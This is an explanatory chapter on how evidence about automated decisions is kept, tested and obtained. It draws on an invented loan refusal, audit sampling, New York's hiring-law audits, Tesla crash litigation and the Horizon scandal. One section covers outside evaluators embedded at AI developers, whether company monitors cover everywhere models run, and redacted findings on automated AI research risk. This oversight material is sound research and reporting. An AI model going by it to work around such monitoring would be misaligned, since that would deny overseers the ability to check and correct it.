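In some cases the public has almost no evidence of what the reviewers saw. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude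 had played in this strike, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts are compatible. The software could have displayed old intelligence while working as designed, and a person could have approved the target without noticing the date. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so we can't infer from that figure how long people spent on this one. To establish what happened, investigators would need the screen for this target, the date shown beside the intelligence, any warnings that reached the person who approved the strike, and a record of what that person opened before approving it, none of which is public.

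### Is this workplace surveillance?

Recording what reviewers see and do is a form of monitoring, and they have good reasons to dislike it. An employer can use a log of every pause to make people work faster or to choose someone to dismiss. In December 2024, the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff. The company had filmed employees continuously and used software that took regular screenshots and counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as inactive time. A lender that recorded its officers' screens all day could face a similar complaint.

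Monitoring can also make the evidence unreliable. If managers reward long reviews, officers will leave files open while they do something else, and the recorded times will no longer show how long they spent reviewing. Rewarding overrides will lead officers to overturn a few harmless refusals each week.

The lender can avoid much of this by recording what happens in the file rather than everything the officer does. It would record only while she has an application open, and only in the lending software, with no camera and no log of her keystrokes or messages. The lender would tell staff what it records, and line managers would see only team figures, not the records themselves. Someone investigating a complaint could open the record for that file, and the officer could read it and add her own account. Staff would know that the lender plants errors to test them, but not when, and no individual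 result would count against them.

These records can also protect the officer. Without them, the lender can tell the applicant that a trained member of staff reviewed her file, and let the officer take the blame for the mistake. If the records show that the screen hid the income warning and that the officer had 30 files to finish that day, the people who designed the screen and set the target have to answer for the mistake too.

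## Testing whether the controls were working

The lender had other safeguards besides the loan officer: a filter that removed health information from the summaries, a second review for refusals near the cut-off, an alarm for misread income figures, and a rule that a manager must approve each new version of the system. The applicant wants to know whether these controls worked on her file, while a regulator may care more about whether they worked reliably all year. The lender needs different evidence to answer each question.

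### Traces of a control on one file

| Control | Trace if it acted | Trace if it had nothing to do | Sign that it didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Summary before and after, and the rule that applied | "Checked, no change" | A decision with no filter entry |
| Second review | Second officer's name, time, pages opened and result | "Not required", with the score | "Required", but no entry from a second officer |
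| Alarm | Both income figures, the limit, who got the alert and what they did | Both figures and the limit | No comparison saved for the file |
| Approval of a new version | Manager's name, exact version, time and conditions | No new version went live | A version that went live before anyone approved it |

Software often leaves out the entries in the third column, because engineers have little reason to log a check that found nothing. Without them, an empty log could mean that the filter found no health information or that somebody had switched it off.

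If a control triggered, the record should include what happened next. Lowenstein Sandler advises buyers of AI governance software to distinguish between products that observe a problem, flag it, send it to a person, block it or modify it, because marketing tends to overstate how much a product enforces. An entry reading "health information detected" could come from a filter that deleted the information or from one that let it through with a note.

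### Why an alarm stayed silent

The alarm in the invented case is separate from the warning on the officer's screen. It alerts the lender's data team when the income the system extracted is at least 50 per cent below the figure on the form. The system extracted €320 for the applicant, which is 90 per cent below the €3,200 on the form, yet the team has no alert from that morning.

The lender can use regular test signals to find out whether the alarm was running. Suppose its software sends an invented application with a misread income through the alarm every 15 minutes, by the same route as real applications, and stops the test before it reaches an officer. If the tests at 09:10 and 09:25 both set off the alarm, it was probably working when the system scored the applicant at 09:15:22 UTC, although a fault lasting a few minutes could have occurred between them. A report every 15 minutes that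 the alarm is switched on would be weaker evidence, because the alarm could be on but receiving no files.

Sequence numbers help the lender find missing log entries. The alarm numbers each file it checks, and the applicant's is 4,812, so the alarm did check it. If the log had jumped from 4,811 to 4,813, an entry would be missing. A file that bypassed the alarm never got a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence. To detect such files, the lender has to compare totals. If it made 385 decisions that week and the alarm checked 371 files, 14 files bypassed the alarm.

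In this case, the configuration history shows why the alarm didn't go off. Two days before the refusal, an engineer raised the limit from 50 to 95 per cent because people who had just changed jobs kept triggering the alarm. The applicant's file had a difference of 90 per cent, so it no longer exceeded the limit. The test signals didn't reveal the change because the invented application had an income misread by a factor of 100, a difference of 99 per cent, which was still above the new limit. The alarm was therefore working as configured, but its design was now too weak to catch one missing zero. The lender next has to find out who approved the new limit.

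If the alarm's log is gone, the lender can still run March's version of the alarm on March's figures. That would show whether the alarm should have gone off, but not whether it was running in March.

### Sampling a whole period

An auditor usually judges whether a control worked reliably by examining a sample of the occasions when it should have operated. The PCAOB standard ranks the ways of testing controls from weakest to strongest evidence: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and redoing the work. An auditor inspecting the second reviews would look for the second officer's entry on each file. Redoing the work would mean rereading the bank statements to see whether she should have objected.

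The size of the sample depends on how high a failure rate the auditor wants to rule out. If a control fails with probability p each time, and the failures are independent, the chance of finding no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be 5 per cent or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, reverses the inequality, so the smallest sample that will do is

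n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For a failure rate of 5 per cent, the required sample is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, rounded up to 59 cases. If all 59 are clean, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, because a control that failed more often would rarely produce such a sample. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the required sample is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up to 299 cases.

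Suppose 1,500 of the lender's files a year need a second review.

| Clean cases in the sample | Failure rate supported, with 95% confidence | Missed reviews that could remain among 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Below about 11.3% | About 170 |
| 59 | Below 5% | About 75 |
| 299 | Below 1% | About 15 |

Auditors often test only about 25 cases of a control that operates many times a day, which is enough to find a control that fails regularly but not one that fails occasionally.

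If one of the 59 cases is a failure, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 8 per cent. A sample planned to allow for one failure needs 93 cases to support a rate below 5 per cent. The auditor shouldn't start with 59 cases and extend the sample to 93 only after finding a failure, because that procedure would pass a control with a true failure rate of 5 per cent about 7.5 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

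### From the sample to the disputed file

Even a properly drawn sample may be weak evidence about the applicant's file, because failures tend to cluster. Suppose the lender missed the second review on 60 files, all in March, when the team was short of staff. That is 4 per cent of the 1,500 files that needed a second review that year, but 48 per cent of the 125 that needed one in March. A random sample of 59 from the whole year would include only about five files from March, and would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing no failures. An auditor whose sample contained no failures would correctly conclude that the failure rate for the year was below 5 per cent, but if the applicant's file was from March, there would still be almost an even chance that it had missed its second review.

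The lender can avoid this problem when the reviews leave entries in a log, because a program can search all 1,500 files, rather than a sample, for a missing second entry in seconds. Sampling is still useful for judging how carefully the second officers worked, since a person has to reread each file. The lender can combine it with the planted errors described earlier.

The formula also assumes that the cases are picked at random. If 150 of the 1,500 reviews failed and a manager chooses 59 files that he knows are in order, the sample will contain no failures. An honest manager can bias the sample too, by leaving out files that are hard to find.

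A less obvious mistake is to draw the sample from the wrong list. If the auditor picks 59 entries from the log of completed second reviews, the sample can't include a refusal that missed its review. The auditor should instead sample from all refusals with scores between 50 and 59, using a list checked against the refusal letters. The two sides should also agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, for example whether a review done the day after the letter went out is late or missing.

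### The two types of SOC 2 report

Many software companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months, and it lists the auditor's tests and any failures those tests found.

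If the software company in the invented case has a Type 1 report dated 31 January, that report gives the lender no evidence that any control operated in March. A Type 2 report for the whole year is better, but the lender should read its scope before relying on it. Security is the only compulsory subject. "Processing integrity", which includes whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is optional, so a clean report could leave out the misreading of salaries. The report may also exclude suppliers such as the developer of the language model.

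Reports also go out of date quickly. In a sponsored post for ISACA, the training company QA notes that the system an auditor assessed six months ago may not be the one running today. The lender would need to know whether the accountant's tests covered the February model.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023, and its experience illustrates how little published audits can prove. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Local Law 144 requires employers that use such a tool to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

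The main figure in the published summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish 0.70 and comply. A rejected candidate learns how the tool treated groups, but not whether it rejected her or what it read in her application.

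The auditor also has a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave it to the auditor or a future standard to determine how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods as long as the summary discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino analysed audits done under the law while building software to automate them, and listed data reliability among the problems they met.

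For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with nothing on its website might have no tool, a tool that it considers exempt, or a tool that it is hiding. The silent alarm poses the same difficulty, but here no outsider has the configuration history.

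The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch employers that break the law. In December 2025, the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but a few borderline cases can't explain a gap this large.

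The auditors also tested complaint handling by calling the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools. Three-quarters of their test calls never reached the department. It had received only two complaints in two years, but with so many calls going astray, that low number was not good evidence that employers were complying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The department most needs to find employers that neither disclose their use of AI nor post an audit, and the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says it had particular trouble in those cases.

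The department has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, and DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. The city council has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Until somebody repeats the Comptroller's test on another set of companies, though, the only evidence that enforcement has improved is the department's promise to adopt those recommendations.

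### Who does the testing

The lender's internal auditors can usually see every system and interview anyone, and they know which teams cut corners. But they work for the lender, which decides whether outsiders read their report. An outside accounting firm has professional standards and a reputation to protect, but the company it examines chooses it, pays it and negotiates the scope. The city department neither employed nor hired the Comptroller's auditors, which may be part of why they found so much more.

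AI developers are harder to test from outside. Apollo Research, a safety lab, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs. Nobody can check that by testing a finished model shortly before release. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let some assessors work inside their companies.

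Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, can use Anthropic's internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment, which involved about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks.

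The result was informative but hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without inside access, METR would have had much less basis for that disagreement.

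A committee of the UK Parliament then asked for the unredacted report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf because the information could help other AI developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request seems reasonable, because Anthropic could share the report with the committee without sharing it with competitors.

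OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the terms for three of the teams at the two companies.

| Team | Access | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Sensitive information in agreed categories |
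| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for four months | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

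Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

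OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before they become public. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it also lets the company change the system before anybody else can check the finding.

Critics say the access falls short of the "employee-like" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. By early December, Apollo's head of research had complained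 that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

Others doubt the whole approach. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR discloses the ties itself, which helps readers judge its work but doesn't remove the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies rarely make precise safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risks.

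The lender has an easier task because its claim is precise. An accountant with no knowledge of AI could test whether "a second officer rereads every refusal within ten points of the cut-off". None of the embedded assessors will examine one applicant's loan file, but the lender can use some of their terms when it hires a tester. The contract should let the tester pick files from the complete list, limit redactions to details such as other customers' names, and allow the tester to say publicly what the lender withheld.

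## Getting evidence that the other side holds

Other companies hold most of the records, so the loan applicant can't hire a tester or decide which files to open. Crash victims and police investigators often start from a similar position. They have to find out which records exist, stop anyone from deleting them, and get copies they can trust.

### Asking in time, and by name

The applicant should begin with a preservation letter, which tells a company to stop deleting anything relevant. She should send it to the lender, the software company and the credit bureau on the day she complains, because each deletes records on its own schedule. Sidley describes a lawsuit in which Meta learned in September 2021 that its opponent, BrandTotal, had relevant logs. Two months later, Meta confirmed that a 30-day automatic deletion process had removed the older ones.

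In the United States, a company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and a letter from the applicant makes it hard for the lender to deny knowing about the dispute. In the EU, Article 18 of the GDPR lets the applicant ask the lender to keep personal data that she needs for a legal claim, even if the lender no longer needs it. That right covers her personal data but not the model or its instructions, so her letter should separately ask the lender to keep those.

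She also has to name the records precisely, because even an honest company can give a useless answer to a vague request.

| Vague request | True but useless answer | Precise request |
|---|---|---|
| "All data about my application" | The form and the refusal letter | The decision record for this application number, including the income the system extracted |
| "The algorithm" | "That is a trade secret" | The model version, instructions, settings and threshold in force at 09:15 UTC that day |
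| "Proof that a person checked" | The review policy | The officer's screen, the pages she opened, and the entry for the second review |
| "The crash data" | A video clip and the call log | Every file the car sent in the hour after the crash, with the server's upload logs |

An outsider can learn the records' names from manuals, privacy notices and staff testimony. The plaintiffs in *Lokken* obtained an order that specifically named the papers of one internal board. If a company replies that it found nothing, the applicant should ask which systems it searched, for which identifiers, and over what period.

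### The missing snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. According to Stempel (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending to look for his dropped phone. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

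The car automatically gathered its camera images and other data into a "collision snapshot" and sent it to Tesla's servers. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the servers confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file marks its space as free, but the contents stay on the chip until new data overwrites them.

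The police soon asked for data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* is hostile to Tesla but quotes the trial transcript at length. In the transcript, David Riso, the highway patrol investigator, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and told him what to write in his request. According to Electrek, the resulting letter did not cover the snapshot.

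In June 2019, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data from the media unit and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the other computer, the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

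Benavides's family sued in 2021 and Angulo in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. From May 2023 onwards, the plaintiffs asked for the crash data. Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Its system normally indexes each snapshot under a "Board ID" for the car's Autopilot computer and stores the separate files under a "trip ID". Tesla said it found neither ID and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had produced all the log data it had.

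The conclusion was wrong, because a file can be on a server without an entry in the index. The plaintiffs couldn't see Tesla's servers, so they needed another copy to prove it.

### Copying the computer before switching it on

In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the highway patrol. According to a hacker who was advising them, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what was on it. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, explained at trial that this was risky because starting the unit launches automatic processes, such as software updates, which could have overwritten the unlinked snapshot.

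An investigator with such a device should work in this order:

1. Record its serial number, its condition and who has had it.
2. Leave it off, and copy the memory chip bit by bit with equipment that can't write to it. The copy must include the space marked as free.
3. Compute a hash of the copy immediately and give it to both sides.
4. Store the original, and examine only a duplicate of the copy.

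The two sides eventually agreed on terms for examining the unit. In October 2024, the hacker, known online as greentheonly, opened a forensic copy on his laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tollefson (2025) reports in *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* that a lawyer for the plaintiffs confirmed hiring him.

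Electrek adds that Moore recovered the file's name, "snapshot_collision_airbag-deployment.tar", its location on Tesla's server, and its checksum, a short hash of its contents. The plaintiffs could then demand that particular file instead of "crash data", and use the checksum to test whether the file Tesla produced was the one the car had sent. According to Electrek, Tesla's server logs showed that the company had stored the file since 6:16 p.m. Pacific time (9:16 p.m. in Florida), two minutes after the crash.

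By 14 April 2025, the court had already recorded that Tesla admitted having the data and that the plaintiffs had everything they had requested, so Electrek's report that Tesla produced the file in May needs correcting. Electrek's claim that Tesla lied and deliberately hid the evidence also needs correcting, because Judge Beth Bloom reviewed the depositions and did not find enough evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it.

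Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" and blamed a "perfect storm". He told the jury that the data helped Tesla's case, so the company would never have thought of hiding it. But a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with a failed search, although it doesn't establish who deleted the copy or why.

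Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable costs of obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video made from it. The plaintiffs had asked her to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or to treat the car as defective. She refused because they hadn't proved bad faith and because they had the recovered data three months before trial.

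### What the snapshot showed

In the video made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away, and later a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 mph, a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said separate log data would show the radar detecting the parked car from over 350 feet away, which is nearly four seconds at that speed.

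Both sides relied on the video. Smith said it proved that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs said it showed that the car detected the danger and gave no warning. According to Electrek, Moore found no alert for the driver to take over, although the car's map data marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

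Both descriptions can be accurate, since the software could have been steering while McGee's foot controlled the speed. An investigator who asks only whether Autopilot was on will miss this. The records need to show what controlled the steering, the speed and the brakes at each moment.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Compensatory damages were about $129 million, so Tesla's share was nearly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it.

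Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia did the same. The Chamber's page on the case lists the appeal as pending.

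The missing data may have affected the verdict, though nobody can tell how much. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs called three witnesses solely on that subject. It says Bloom ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". A company that finds its records late risks losing a jury's trust even if the judge accepts that it made a mistake.

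Other claimants may not be able to use the plaintiffs' method. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract it from a car that crashed today. If he is right, claimants will depend more on the manufacturer's copy, and on asking for it early.

### The Texas crash

Crash data can also count against the person who blames the software. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that an automated driving system was engaged. Avila's family sued Butler and Tesla within a week, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026).

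The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its first findings on 15 July. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) says Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more advanced Tesla system that still leaves the driver responsible. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at over 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed.

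Butler may therefore have been right that he had switched the system on, but it wasn't controlling the speed. The pedal data does not show why he pressed the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so The Next Web's summary that the driver caused the crash goes further than the agency has.

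Tesla was much quicker to disclose data that helped it. Its head of AI published the pedal reading on X three days after the crash, as Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) notes. The post was accurate, but a claimant shouldn't have to accept a figure the manufacturer chose to publish. The NTSB used data recovered from the car and had a separate record of the car's path from security camera footage.

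### Sanctions in US courts

If a company says it has no record, the claimant should ask the court to order a proper search before asking for sanctions. Sidley describes *Tan v. Konnektive Rewards* (2023), in which the defendants wanted sanctions because the plaintiff had failed to preserve evidence on her phone. The judge refused, partly because they had never asked the court to make her produce it. They also hadn't shown that the evidence couldn't be recovered from another source.

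US federal courts have two main powers, both under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 37(b) covers a party that disobeys a court order, and Bloom considered it in *Benavides*. Rule 37(e) covers electronic data that a party has lost. It applies only if the party had a duty to keep the data and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as allowing extra evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data before telling the jury to assume the data was unfavourable or ending the case.

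An accidental loss therefore often has mild consequences. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016) states that the preservation rules "do not demand perfection". That leniency is reasonable for one lost email, but it leaves a claimant in a weak position if the missing log was the only evidence of what a system did.

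Judges have imposed severe penalties for destroying evidence. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a case in which the self-driving company WeRide sued a rival, AllRide. AllRide left an automatic deletion setting on, which destroyed company-wide emails from before mid-March 2019. It discovered this in June but told the court only in August, the night before a hearing. The judge struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against them, so they lost the chance to contest liability.

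Tesla received a harsher ruling in a different Florida case. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla produced 123,000 pages of internal reports, photos, videos and test documents four days before a sanctions hearing in July 2025, though the court had ordered disclosure in 2023. In October, the state judge found that Tesla had disregarded his orders wilfully or deliberately. Electrek's article on the attorneys general wrongly attributes this finding to the judge in *Benavides*, who had reached the opposite conclusion.

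### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) can penalise a company for withholding evidence even if nobody proves intent. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Its definition of a product includes software and AI systems, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

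Suppose a driver-assistance system sold in 2027 steers a car into a wall. An injured passenger first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The passenger must still show that the defect caused her injury, although the court presumes this if the injury is typical of that kind of defect.

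The rule may not help her if the manufacturer deleted the logs before she asked for them, because the manufacturer could argue that it had nothing left to disclose. She might then rely on another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She would only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely.

The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A car sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive, which has no such disclosure duty and requires the victim to prove the defect. But a recital to the new directive treats a product as newly marketed when a software update substantially modifies it, so lawyers will probably argue about updates.

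Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but a claimant has to check what her own country has enacted. If her country misses the deadline, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

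The directive won't help the loan applicant because it doesn't cover the purely financial harm of a refused loan. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. The applicant therefore depends on her data protection rights and her country's court procedures.

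### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A demand to preserve evidence can affect people outside the dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. It wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that the system reproduced its journalism. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it, and the publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete theirs.

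On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order affected most consumer accounts, but not Enterprise customers or businesses that had an agreement with OpenAI to store none of their data. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its promises to users worldwide. Wang refused to let one user join the case to defend his privacy. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

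The publishers had a fair point, because nobody can search a conversation after OpenAI has erased it. But the order covered an enormous number of conversations about health, relationships and work to preserve what was probably a tiny number of relevant ones. Keeping the data also created a risk of theft or later misuse, even if the publishers never saw most of it.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to retain those it had already saved. The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI said that over 99.99 per cent of them were irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample in November, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

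A sample is a sensible compromise for finding out how often a system does something, but a person who disputes one answer needs the record of her own conversation. The loan applicant should therefore ask the lender to preserve her complete file and the version of the system it used in March. If she also suspects discrimination, she can ask for a random sample of other applicants' files with the names removed. The court may still need to restrict who sees those files, since a salary, a job title and a postcode together can be enough to identify someone.

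## How courts test computer records

An applicant who gets all the lender's records may still disagree with the lender about what they prove. A computer record is authentic if it is what the party producing it says it is, for example the lender's log entry from March. It is reliable if the process that created it gives correct results, and sufficient if it proves the point in dispute.

A record can pass one test and fail another. The entry giving the applicant's income as €320 may be authentic even though the system misread her salary. It is good evidence of the figure the system used, but not of what she earned. The entry "confirmed, 10:02 UTC" may be authentic and correct, but it isn't enough to show that the officer read the file. Tamper-evident methods help mainly with authenticity.

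### The Post Office Horizon case

The best-known warning about trusting computer records is a British case involving ordinary accounting software, not AI. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most British post offices. In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

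Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. One fault, which came to light in 2015, could make Horizon record a cash delivery several times if the user pressed Enter on a frozen screen. In one branch, it recorded an £8,000 delivery four times, so the accounts showed £32,000 and the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Each of the four entries looked like a normal delivery.

The Post Office and Fujitsu knew about some of the faults. In 2010, their staff discussed one that had affected about 60 branches and noted that it might have an impact on court cases about Horizon. One remedy they considered was to write a new figure into a branch's accounts from outside. Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

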